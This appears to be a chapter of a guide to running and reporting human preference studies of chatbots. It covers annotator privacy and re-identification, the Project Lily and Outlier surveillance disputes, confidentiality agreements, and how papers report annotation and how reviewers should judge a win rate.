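The safest way to handle personal data is not to collect it. The example team wants to compare younger and older annotators, so it needs their age groups but not their dates of birth, and it doesn't need their names because Prolific handles the payments. It should turn off the recording of IP addresses, which many survey tools save by default. It should also read any written reasons for votes before publishing them, since they may contain identifying details, such as "I'm a midwife in Galway and this dose is wrong".

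A platform ID can reveal a name. Mechanical Turk identified workers to researchers only by a 14-character code, which most people assumed was anonymous. Lease, Hullman and colleagues (2013) showed in *Mechanical Turk is Not Anonymous* that it wasn't, because Amazon used the same code for everything else a person did on its sites. According to UT Austin News' *Amazon's Online Workforce Not So Anonymous After All* (2013), a web search for a worker's code often turned up product reviews and wish lists, and often a real name and photograph. Anyone who downloaded a research file with these codes could therefore learn how a named person had answered.

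Amazon told the researchers that it was unlikely to break the link. In the announcement *Mechanical Turk is not anonymous*, Lease (2013) urged other researchers not to post worker IDs online, adding that workers had explicitly asked for this. The problem may have shrunk since then. *Anonymizing MTurk WorkerIDs* reports that a search for the researcher's own ID found nothing, but the researcher had been a worker only briefly.

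The team should replace platform IDs with random codes as soon as it has paid everyone. CloudResearch's *Anonymize Mechanical Turk Worker IDs* describes a tool that puts encrypted codes in the downloaded file, so researchers do not have to replace the IDs by hand. Hashing the IDs is a common shortcut, but it protects them only weakly. A hash function turns any text into a code that is hard to reverse, but someone with a list of worker IDs can hash them all and look for matches. Mechanical Turk had about 500,000 workers in 2013, and an ordinary laptop can hash that many IDs in about a second.

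The team should keep the key, the list that links codes to IDs, in a separate encrypted file that only one or two people can open. As long as the key exists, the votes are pseudonymised, so the team can find and delete one person's votes on request. The votes also remain personal data under the GDPR.

The team deletes the key on 30 April, the date in its consent form. It also has to delete every copy, including backups, email attachments and the payment file from the platform. Prolific will still have its own record of who took part and when. If the published votes include the exact time of each click, someone with access to both records could match votes to participants. The team should publish how long each vote took instead of the time of day, and shuffle the order of the annotators.

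### Recognising one student among 30

Removing names and IDs isn't enough if an annotator's traits are unusual. Suppose the example team recruits 30 students from one university course and records their year, gender and first language:

| | English, women | English, men | Polish, women | Polish, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second year | 7 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Third year | 5 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

At least six students share each year of study, gender and first language, and at least two share any combination of two of these traits. But only one student is a second-year woman whose first language is Polish. Her teacher, and any classmate who knows that she took part, can find her 30 votes, her reading times and the checks she failed.

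This also makes the consent form misleading. The team promised that it would not know whose answers were whose after it deleted the key, but it could still recognise hers.

The data can also expose the two second-year Polish men. Each can recognise his own votes and so knows that the other set is his classmate's. If both failed the attention checks, other people can learn this without working out which row is whose.

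A common rule is to publish only combinations of traits that at least five people share. Statisticians call this k-anonymity, where k is the size of the smallest group. In this example, leaving out the year still leaves a group of two, and leaving out gender leaves groups of three. Leaving out first language works because the smallest remaining group is the six third-year men. The team could also publish first language alone, since six students speak Polish.

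Splitting a student's three traits across separate files doesn't prevent them from being linked if each file contains the student's votes. With three possible verdicts on each of 30 pairs, there are about 206 trillion possible sets of votes, so two identical sets almost certainly come from the same student. Anyone could match the votes to join the files and recover all three traits.

Tables of totals can also reveal how one person voted. Suppose the team reports that model A won 130 of the 240 votes by second-year women, and 112 of the 210 votes by second-year women whose first language is English. If the only other second-year woman in the study is a Polish student, subtraction shows that she chose A in 18 of her 30 votes. The team needs to check all its published tables together, because tables that look harmless alone may reveal a person's votes when combined.

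Annotators are harder to identify when nobody knows who took part. If a national sample of crowdworkers includes one Polish-speaking woman in her thirties, thousands of people may fit that description. A file that would be safe for a large online sample can therefore be unsafe for a class of 30, where everyone knows each other.

### The case for releasing individual votes

A team could avoid most of these risks by publishing only the overall win rate, but other researchers could then do little to check it. Even the example team's plan to publish votes without codes would hide which 30 votes came from the same person, so readers could not tell whether the 900 votes carry as much information as 900 independent votes or only as much as the 367 calculated earlier.

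Giving each annotator a new random code in the published file solves this problem, though the consent form has to mention the code. The code also adds a small risk, because a friend who remembers a few of someone's votes could use them to find the rest.

Traits are valuable for a different reason, since other researchers need them to compare groups or reweight the votes.

Kirk and colleagues released a lot of data in PRISM, including participants' conversations, coded ratings and profiles. They wanted to show individual disagreement, which published datasets often lose by reducing several people's labels to a majority vote.

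To protect participants, the PRISM researchers obtained informed consent, replaced the original IDs, checked the data for personal information, and banned users of the dataset from trying to identify anyone. They still acknowledge that "privacy risks remain", especially because the conversations are sensitive. They asked many participants to raise controversial subjects or personal values, and people wrote about abortion, religion and their relationships.

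The release is defensible because the dataset was meant for comparing people, and 1,500 participants from many countries are harder to recognise than 30 classmates. But participants from countries with few recruits are easier to pick out, and what someone writes in a conversation can identify them even if their survey answers do not. The ban gives honest researchers a clear rule, but it cannot prevent misuse by someone who has already downloaded the file.

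The example study carries less risk because its annotators only vote on prompts that the team wrote. For a crowd sample, the team could publish the votes with new random codes and broad age groups. For the 30 students, it would be safer to publish the votes without any traits and share the traits only with researchers who explain why they need them and sign an agreement not to identify anyone. This makes reanalysis slower, but it helps protect the privacy of students who will keep seeing one another every week.

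### Private details in prompts

The example team wrote its own prompts, so it could invent every name in them. Real conversations are better evidence of what users ask for, but those users may not expect strangers to read what they wrote.

Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors read a user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, and rate and critique several ChatGPT answers. They sometimes see the whole conversation. According to instruction guides that Cox saw, OpenAI uses this work to make the chatbot less flattering and less inclined to present itself as human.

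The contractors do not see usernames, but a "user memories summary" sometimes appears above the prompt, describing what the person has used ChatGPT for. It can include where the person may live. As with the students, several harmless details may together identify one person. Here, the contractors also see whatever the user confided to ChatGPT, and some users had asked it to keep the conversation private.

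OpenAI says it first runs the conversations through a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information. The company acknowledges that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous references, and sometimes removes too much or too little. Under the guides, contractors must escalate any personal information they come across, but they will already have read it.

Even a good filter misses many identifying details at this scale. If 5% of conversations contain something that identifies a person, and the filter catches 95% of them, contractors will still see 25 such conversations in every 10,000. These rates are invented, since Cox does not report how often the filter fails.

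In a small study, someone on the team can read every real prompt before any annotator sees it. Reading 300 prompts at a minute each takes about five hours. The team should replace private details with invented ones instead of blanking them out. If it deletes the city from a request for restaurants, for example, neither model can give a useful answer, and the votes will be weak evidence of which model recommends restaurants better. Substituting another city of similar size lets both models answer and keeps the comparison fair.

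The people who wrote the prompts should also know that annotators may read them. When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users about human review, the company did not answer, and it pointed to a help page only after the story came out. A contractor told 404 Media that users probably did not imagine anyone reading their conversations. Other companies use human reviewers too. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) says that Anthropic does so for users who opt in, and that Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

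### The EU ruling on pseudonymised data

One defence of such projects is that a conversation without a username is no longer personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar argument in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked the former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank for comments. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, which did not have the key. The SRB's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data.

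The court held that a person's opinion is information about that person, because it expresses their thinking. It also held that coded data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which had the key, but might not be for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying who wrote them.

The SRB still had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their data. Constantin explains that this duty applies when an organisation collects the data, and depends on whether that organisation can identify the people, regardless of whether the recipient can. The case arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions, but these largely use the same definitions as the GDPR.

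Suppose the example team plans to send its coded votes to a statistician at another university. Because the votes are opinions about chatbots, they are personal data for the team as long as it has the key, but they might not be for the statistician, who doesn't have it. The team must still tell annotators beforehand that it will share the votes, and name the statistician or at least the kind of recipient.

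Constantin applies the same reasoning to Project Lily. If that reasoning is right, OpenAI had to inform European users when it collected their conversations, even if a contractor could not tell who wrote them. This is a journalist's reading of the ruling, and it does not settle whether OpenAI's existing notices and help page are clear enough to meet that duty.

### The complaints against Outlier

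Annotators can also lose their privacy while they work. Outlier, a platform run by the American company Scale AI, pays freelancers to write prompts and rank chatbots' answers. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), the Vienna-based privacy group noyb announced that it had filed five complaints against Scale on 27 October, each on behalf of one worker. Two went to Austria's regulator and one each to the regulators of France, Italy and the Netherlands. According to *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026), no single regulator takes the lead because Scale has no main base in the EU.

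The complaints make three accusations:

- Outlier's pages contain tracking software from other companies, including advertisers, that follows people while they work.
- Workers must repeatedly prove their identity to a company called Persona with official documents and videos of their faces.
- Scale did not answer workers who asked for copies of their data.

EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that on 22 May, one Dutch worker's browser connected to trackers linked to LinkedIn, Google and several analytics companies. The French complaint alleges that a tool called Fullstory recorded cursor movements and typing, and contacted its servers every few seconds. *No boundaries*, an older study of such "session replay" tools by Englehardt, Acar and Narayanan, explains that they can record keystrokes, mouse movements and scrolling, along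 with the full contents of a page.

Much of the technical evidence comes from DiPLab, a research group on platform work that helped noyb with the complaints. DiPLab found that the record of a work session could be turned into a video replay of the whole session, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. According to a ChatGPT summary published in Hetzscholdt's *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints* (2026), the researchers interviewed about 35 workers in 13 European countries, examined the browser traffic of 11, and read 94 annotation manuals.

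Traffic from 11 browsers is good evidence that data left those browsers, but it does not show how many of Outlier's more than 900,000 freelancers had data sent in the same way, what permission a worker had given, or what the receiving company did with the data. *outlier.ai*, a page about the site by the tracker-blocking company Ghostery, lists 39 trackers, including Facebook's and TikTok's. This supports the claim that Outlier uses such tools, but the count covers the whole site and may include trackers on public pages that workers do not use for their tasks.

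On 28 October, Scale rejected the claims as "unfounded and inaccurate". It says that it discloses its practices, that workers consent to them, and that it uses them to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential projects and pay people accurately. It also says that it does not sell workers' data or use it to train customers' models.

Those reasons explain some of the monitoring better than the rest. A face check can show that the person who passed a language test is the person now doing the work, but it is hard to see how sending page details to TikTok or LinkedIn helps with fraud or payment. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Outlier's privacy policy mentions sharing data with advertising networks, but for marketing. Disclosing this sharing does not by itself provide a legal basis for it, and EU rules normally require consent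 for advertising trackers.

On some projects, Scale also uses a tool that captures a worker's screen about once a minute. According to Popular AI, the images can include other browser tabs, private notifications and information about other people. Scale normally deletes the images after seven days but can keep screen video for 90 days. Workers switch on the tool themselves, and those who refuse can't do paid sessions on projects that require it.

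In its notice about this tool, Scale gives its legitimate interests, rather than consent, as its legal basis under the GDPR. That may well be the sounder choice when people who refuse lose paid work. But Scale then has to show that it needs the images and that its interests outweigh the workers' privacy. This choice also fits awkwardly with a public reply that stresses workers' consent. Face checks must meet a stricter standard, because the GDPR allows the use of biometric data to identify people only under narrow exceptions, such as explicit consent.

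By 3 November, no regulator had found that Scale broke the law, and noyb's announcement gave no date for a decision. A quick decision seems unlikely. FES, a German political foundation, describes enforcement of workplace data protection in Europe as marked by "fragmentation and underenforcement".

Under the GDPR, a research team normally has one month to answer an annotator who asks for their data. The team will struggle to meet that deadline if votes, payment files and recordings are spread across several people's laptops. It should list what data it holds, and where, before the first annotator starts.

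### Verifying annotators with less data

The Outlier dispute reflects a real conflict. A team that wants to know whether annotators are who they say they are, read the answers and made their own choices has to collect information about them. The more convincing the proof, the more private the information tends to be:

| Check | What it can record | A less intrusive version |
|---|---|---|
| Gold pairs | How often someone misses the better answer | Keep the scores and delete the single answers |
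| Reading times | When and how long someone works | Keep the seconds per pair, not the time of day |
| Log of pasting and tab switching | Browsing habits and perhaps the pasted text | Count the events without saving any text |
| Screen images | Everything on the screen, including other people's messages | Have some annotators work in a supervised room |
| Official documents and face videos | Legal identity and facial measurements | Let the platform check them and report only a pass or fail |

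Intrusive checks are also less conclusive than they look. If the example team captured 30 annotators' screens once a minute for three hours, it would have 5,400 images to store and protect. The images would show an annotator who opened a chatbot in another tab, but not one who used a chatbot on a phone. Either a person would have to review the images or the team would have to rely on software that makes mistakes. On Outlier, an automated detection can get an annotator's account suspended or their pay withheld, in severe cases after a single image.

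Using an outside company for monitoring can spread the data further. Researchers at Northeastern University tested nine workplace monitoring platforms and found that all nine passed workers' identifying details, such as names and email addresses, to other companies. The recipients included Facebook, Google and Microsoft. A team that buys such a tool should first try it on a test account and check where the browser sends data.

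The example team has little reason to watch annotators' screens. It pays each annotator $48, and a wrong result would embarrass the team but not endanger anyone. It can answer most of its questions with gold pairs, reading times and a supervised comparison group. Stronger checks are easier to justify when a team uses the votes to decide whether a medical chatbot is safe to release, or when a study needs licensed doctors and anyone could claim to be one. Even then, a team can check a doctor's licence without filming the doctor.

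Before annotators start, the team should tell them what monitoring data it will collect. It should also set a separate deletion date for that data. Once the team has decided whose votes to exclude and dealt with any appeals, it no longer needs a log of who switched tabs. It can keep the number of people it excluded and the reasons.

### What a confidentiality agreement should cover

Companies that test unreleased models usually ask annotators to sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreement typically covers the models' answers, the instructions, the name of the client and anything else the company calls confidential. It may last for years after the work ends, and an annotator who breaks it risks dismissal or a lawsuit.

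Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A company can lose its lead if screenshots of a new model appear months before the launch. A gold pair is no longer useful for checking annotators once its answer is posted on a crowdworkers' forum. And if the prompts come from real users, annotators should keep the details confidential permanently, because personal details can still embarrass those users after the model is released.

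These reasons do not justify keeping secret the annotators' pay, their hours or the effect of the work on their health. That secrecy mainly protects the company from criticism. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, argue that companies have long hidden the workers in their supply chains from public view, and that this makes the workers' conditions more precarious. They used the GDPR to examine conditions that are hard to see from outside, which is another reason workers' requests for their data matter.

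A broad confidentiality agreement can also stop annotators from getting help. Suppose an annotator reads dozens of conversations about suicide and starts sleeping badly. If everything in the conversations is confidential, the annotator may be afraid to describe them to a doctor or counsellor. Many data workers already have little support. In the survey by the Communications Workers of America, only 23% had health insurance through their employer.

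The same fear can keep dangers hidden. An annotator may notice that a model gives teenagers advice on hiding an eating disorder, report it to a supervisor, and hear nothing more. An internal reporting channel is useful but cannot be the only one, because the complaint may be about the company itself.

The law protects some disclosures whatever the contract says. EU whistleblower rules protect both employees and self-employed people who report certain breaches of EU law, including breaches of data protection. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or an official solely to report a suspected violation of the law. Most private-sector employees there may also discuss their pay and conditions with one another, but this right does not cover independent contractors, and Outlier classifies its workers as contractors.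 An annotator without a lawyer is unlikely to know any of this and may stay silent.

Cox's reporting on Project Lily relied on leaked documents and real prompts but quoted none of the prompts, to protect sources. Readers learned that contractors read ChatGPT conversations, but not what any particular user had written. A confidentiality agreement can likewise keep the contents of prompts secret while letting annotators say that the work exists.

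Suppose model B in the example study is an unreleased model from a company. The team could use wording like this, after asking a lawyer to adapt it:

> Chatbot B is not public yet. Please do not share its answers, what it can do or our test questions until its release or 31 December, whichever comes first. If a question contains details about a real person, please keep those details private, even after the study. You can talk to anyone about your pay, your hours, the kind of work you do and how it affects you. You can tell a doctor, counsellor, lawyer, trade union, our ethics board or a public authority whatever they need to know to help you or look into a problem, including what a chatbot wrote. Please leave out the names of people in the questions unless they are needed. If something worries you, you can also tell us (name, email, telephone). We will not reduce your pay or exclude you from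 future studies for raising a concern.

Without the fixed end date, annotators would be bound to confidentiality for good if the company cancelled the model before releasing it. If the company insists on stricter terms, the team can ask which secret the extra wording protects. If the company answers only that it always uses this contract, the team has good grounds to refuse.

Annotators should see the agreement with the consent form, before the ten-minute test. An annotator who first sees it after an hour of work has to choose between signing and giving up the rest of the pay.

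## Reporting a study and judging one

Readers of a published preference study cannot question its annotators or see their test results. They have to judge the win rate by what the researchers chose to report, which often leaves out details that could change the conclusion.

### What papers report about annotators

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 natural language processing (NLP) papers published in Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) venues from 2018 to 2025. In 353 of the tasks (13%), annotators compared or ranked items, as they do in a preference study. The rest were tasks such as labeling texts or rating them on a scale.

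Twelve people first coded 72 tasks from 41 papers by hand and settled their disagreements, which took about €6,300 worth of working time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then extracted the same 26 details from the other papers. On the hand-coded papers, Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.606 between the model and the settled labels, compared with 0.585 between two people coding separately.

That comparison slightly favours the model, because settled labels contain fewer mistakes than one person's first attempt. Against people's original labels, the model's alpha was 0.602, but its percentage agreement was 74.8%, compared with 79.2% between two people. The model was roughly as reliable as a human coder, and neither was very reliable on every detail.

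| Detail | Share of tasks with this detail |
|---|---|
| Source of the annotators | 90.4% |
| Expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Number of annotators | 63.0% |
| Whether the annotators received pay | 55.9% |
| A measure of agreement | 39.8% |
| Guidelines that others can use | 34.1% |
| Exact pay | 27.9% |
| Language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training | 18.7% |
| Age | 5.4% |

The figure for expertise makes reporting look better than it was, because it includes the 39.8% of tasks that the model judged to require no special knowledge. Only 46.7% of the papers' tasks came with a description of what the annotators knew. The figure for pay includes the 13.5% of tasks done for free, often by the researchers themselves. The figure for agreement is a little unfair to researchers because it also counts tasks with a single annotator, where agreement between annotators can't be measured.

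Kunilovskaya and colleagues found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for 34 terms, such as "human evaluation" and "crowdworker". They compared these papers with a random sample of 3,000, of which 1,085 contained annotation. Where the two sets differed significantly, the gap averaged 5.2 percentage points and occasionally reached 16 to 18, but neither set was consistently higher. They warn that their rates may still be optimistic, because people who mention annotation in an abstract may also describe it more fully.

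A detail missing from a paper is also weak evidence about what happened in the study. A team may have trained its annotators for a week and left this out to save space.

The audit did not cover consent or ethics review. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to look for both in papers from two large AI conferences. Among NeurIPS papers from 2021 and 2022 that collected data from people, 53.6% reported an ethics review, 43.8% reported consent and 33.6% reported pay. Among such papers at AAAI from 2021 to 2023, 9.9% reported an ethics review, 2.6% reported consent and 19.5% reported pay. These figures are older than the audit's, and McKee calls the assessment exploratory.

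### Scoring a report

Kunilovskaya and colleagues gave each task a score for completeness:

score = details reported / details that apply.

Ten details apply to every task: guidelines, source of the annotators, training, expertise, language proficiency, education, number of annotators, number of items, pay, and any filtering of the results. Six more depend on the design. For example, agreement does not apply when each item has only one annotator, and screening applies only to crowdworkers. For research on subjective or social uses of language, such as hate speech, the score also includes the annotators' age, gender, country of birth, country of residence and political orientation.

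Suppose the example team writes only that 30 Prolific workers who had passed a test judged 300 pairs for $16 an hour, with three votes on each pair and an alpha of 0.18. The team has reported five of the ten universal details: the source of the annotators, their number, the number of items, pay and expertise. Expertise counts as reported because choosing a preferred answer takes no special knowledge. The team has left out guidelines, training, language, education and filtering.

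Four of the other six details apply, and the team reported them all: the measure of agreement, its value, the number of votes per pair and the screening test. The number of pairs per annotator does not count because readers can calculate it, and the method of settling disagreements does not count because annotators did not write open-ended answers. The score is therefore 9/14, or 64%. If the study were about hate speech, the five personal traits would be added to the denominator and the score would fall to 9/19, or 47%.

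The score is useful for following a field over time but poorly suited to judging a single preference study. It gives the same credit for an alpha of 0.02 as for one of 0.80. It gives no credit for randomizing sides or hiding the models' names, although failing to do either could ruin the result.

### Model evaluations and the 2022 checklist

In every year of the audit, researchers who used annotators to evaluate models reported less than those who used them to build datasets. They more often left out recruitment, pay, training and quality control. This is probably because the labels are the main product of a dataset paper, while a human evaluation may get one paragraph in a paper about a new model. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also suspect that some researchers who evaluated their own models did not say that they were the annotators. Most preference studies are model evaluations, so the averages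 in the table probably overstate how well researchers document preference studies.

In 2022, the ACL introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data, experiments and annotators. Average scores, which had been rising since 2018, rose slightly more than expected that year and then more slowly than before, so the checklist brought no clear jump. Scores for dataset papers levelled off at the same time, so the growing share of model evaluations does not fully explain the slowdown.

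This is not strong evidence that the checklist failed. The audit covers only four years on either side of the change, and NeurIPS had introduced a similar checklist in 2021, which may have already influenced the same researchers. Some details that the ACL asks about became much more common between 2018–2021 and 2022–2025. The share of tasks with usable guidelines rose from 20% to 40%, and the share with information about pay rose from 37% to 63%. Filtering of annotations, which the checklist does not mention, went from 28% to 24%. But researchers also became more likely to give the number of annotators, although the checklist has no separate question about that.

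### What the checklists ask

Authors who submit a paper to ACL Rolling Review, the peer-review system of the Association for Computational Linguistics, answer five questions about annotators. They name the section that contains the information for each "yes", and explain why or supply the missing information for each "no".

*The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) quotes the questions about annotators that NeurIPS introduced in 2021. NeurIPS (2026) adds rules of conduct in its handbook for authors and reviewers.

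| | ACL checklist | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Full text, with screenshots and warnings about risks | Full text and screenshots (2021 checklist) |
| Pay | Amount per task, and whether it is fair where the annotators live | Hourly wage and total spent (2021 checklist); at least the local minimum wage (2026 rules) |
| Consent | Whether and how people agreed, for example whether crowdworkers knew how the team would use their data | Explicit consent for datasets about real people, or a reason for its absence (2026 rules) |
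| Ethics review | Approval or exemption | The institution's own process or, if it has none, an informal equivalent such as review by peers (2026 rules) |

The ACL's question on pay also covers recruitment, and its fifth question covers the annotators' basic demographics and location. None of the five covers language tests, attention checks, exclusions or agreement between annotators, so a team can answer "yes" to all of them and still leave readers unable to judge its win rate.

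### Whether anyone verifies the answers

Reviewers at both organisations take the answers into account, but a justified "no" is not a reason to reject a paper. ACL Rolling Review rejects submissions without review if authors systematically fail to cite sections or give reasons, and may do the same for misleading answers. Reviewers can tell the editor about a badly completed checklist, but under the *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* that alone does not justify a full ethics review.

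NeurIPS rejects papers that lack the checklist and publishes the answers with each accepted paper. It can also withdraw a paper's published status if the research broke its code of ethics. In 2024 it tested a language model that checked authors' answers and suggested improvements. According to *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024), only authors could use it, to avoid biasing the reviews. Reviewers therefore could not use it to detect false answers, though it could help honest authors write fuller ones.

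The ACL began publishing completed checklists with EMNLP 2025, one of its main conferences. ACL Rolling Review hopes that authors will take more care when others can see their answers (*EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025).

Many authors completed their checklists with little care. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 3,214 checklists. In the main track, 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" were empty or had at most ten words. Length is a crude measure, since "the annotators were the authors" is a complete answer in five words. Contradictory answers are harder to excuse, and they appeared in 281 of 1,809 main-track checklists (15.5%). In these, authors answered "no" to a general question, such as whether they had used annotators, and then "yes" to a question that only made sense if they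 had. All these papers had passed review, so either nobody noticed the contradictions or nobody insisted on correcting them.

Jinnath and Zhao also report that authors answered "yes" far less often to the questions on annotators than to the others. Many papers involve no annotators, so this difference is weak evidence about the authors' honesty or care.

Reviewers can compare a checklist with the paper, though Jinnath and Zhao doubt that many have time to look up every section. Reviewers normally have no access to payment records, consent forms or an ethics board's letter. A "yes" on the checklist therefore helps them find the information but is poor evidence that it is true.

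### A model paragraph

The example team could report its study like this. The results are invented, but they fit the design and the numbers used so far:

> We compared models A and B on 300 English prompts we wrote (Appendix A). We hid the models' names and randomised which answer appeared on the left. On Prolific, 45 adults in the United States took a ten-minute reading test, and 33 passed. Thirty of them each judged 30 pairs, plus ten pairs with a known better answer, over four sittings (instructions in Appendix B). Following a rule set in advance, we excluded three people who missed more than two of the ten known answers, and gave their pairs to the other three people who had passed the test. The final 30 annotators cast 900 votes, three on each pair: 480 for A, 300 for B and 120 ties. Counting ties as half, A won 60% (95% confidence interval 55–65%, allowing for repeated votes by person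 and by prompt). Including the excluded votes, A won 59%. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.18, using the labels A, B and tie. Fifteen annotators were under 35, and 22 spoke English as their first language. We paid $2.67 for the test, whatever the result, and $64 for the main task, which took a median of 3 hours 50 minutes. We asked people not to use chatbots but could not verify that they complied. Our ethics board judged the study exempt. Everyone agreed to the consent form in Appendix C, which explained that we would publish the votes. Annotators promised not to share model B's answers before its release, but could discuss their pay and working conditions with anyone.

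This takes about 270 words, and a team short of space can move part of it to an appendix. It scores 12/14, or 86%, by the audit's method. The missing details are training and education, which don't matter much here because the team wanted people's own preferences and tested their reading directly.

The low alpha would worry some reviewers, but people can reasonably prefer different answers, and the interval already accounts for the repeated votes. The 59% is more informative because it shows the exclusions did not produce the result. It is also useful that the team disclosed the risk about chatbots, which they could not rule out.

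The team gives age and first language as separate totals. In a study of 30 classmates, even these totals might need to be less specific to keep anyone from recognising a student.

### A weak paragraph and a reviewer's questions

Now suppose a team reports the same win rate in two sentences:

> Three fluent students gave consent and compared the two models' answers. Model A won 60% of the comparisons, with substantial agreement.

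Nothing here is necessarily false, and the study may have been a good one. A reviewer should ask:

| Words in the report | Questions for the authors |
|---|---|
| "Three" | Did all three judge every pair? How many votes did each cast? |
| "fluent" | In which language? Did you test them, or did they tell you? |
| "students" | What do they study? Do they work on the models or for one of you? Are the models' users like them? |
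| "gave consent" | What did you tell them first? Does any of you grade them? What did they receive, and could they refuse without losing it? |
| "compared" | What were the instructions? Did you hide the models' names and randomise the sides? |
| "60%" | Of how many votes, on which prompts? How did you count ties? Did you leave out any votes or people? |
| "substantial agreement" | Which coefficient, what value, and what labels did you use? |

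The answer to the first question alone could make the result inconclusive. If the three students each judged all 300 pairs, the study has 900 votes, as many as the example team's, but each student cast 300 of them. If one person's votes have a correlation of 0.05, as the earlier examples assumed, the variance is 1 + 299 × 0.05, or about 16, times what it would be with independent votes. The 900 votes are then only as informative as about 56 independent ones. If they split as in the model paragraph, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 72%. This interval includes 50%, so an even split is plausible, and high agreement among three friends from one laboratory would not change that.

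Three people may be enough to judge which answer is factually correct, provided they know the subject and check the facts. The reviewer should therefore first ask what the 60% is supposed to show.

### Which omissions lower trust in the win rate

When a paper omits a detail, a reviewer can consider whether a plausible answer would change which model wins. For example, if model A always appeared on the left and annotators clicked left automatically in a fifth of the votes, model A would get 60% of all votes even if the rest were evenly split. So if a paper doesn't mention randomizing sides, screen position could explain its result.

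Undisclosed exclusions can do as much damage. Suppose the team started with 40 annotators and dropped ten who chose A only 20% of the time. The 30 in the report chose A 60% of the time, but the win rate among all 40 would have been (30 × 60% + 10 × 20%)/40 = 50%. The reviewer should also trust the win rate less if the paper doesn't report the number of annotators, how prompts were chosen, how ties were treated or any link between the annotators and the researchers. Missing evidence of language proficiency matters most when the claim is about fluency or correctness, and a missing agreement figure matters more for claims about correctness than for claims about taste.

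Other omissions concern only ethics, such as leaving out the ethics board's decision, the wording of the consent form, the date for deleting names, the terms of a confidentiality agreement or whether people who failed a check were still paid. If the example team had never asked a board about its study, its 900 votes would be just as good as evidence of which model people prefer, though the annotators might have a serious complaint and an editor might be right to refuse the paper. For the same reason, a detailed ethics statement doesn't make a win rate more credible.

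Pay matters both ethically and for the quality of the data. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a review of survey research on AI, found 35 papers that did not report whether participants were paid. It notes that this omission hides incentives that could have affected the results, and cites evidence that people who consider their pay unfairly low give worse data. Pressure on students raises the same two concerns, because a student who could not refuse the task may hurry through it. If a study reports that its annotators did well on gold pairs spread through the whole session, low pay or pressure is less likely to have distorted the votes, but it is still an ethical problem.

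A reviewer should ask about a missing detail before lowering a score, because the author may have left it out in a hurry. The example team could answer every question above from its records in an afternoon. If authors cannot say how they assigned sides or whom they excluded, the reviewer should ask them to withdraw the claim that people prefer A or collect the votes again. If they cannot produce the ethics board's decision, new votes would not help, and the editor should raise the matter with their institution.
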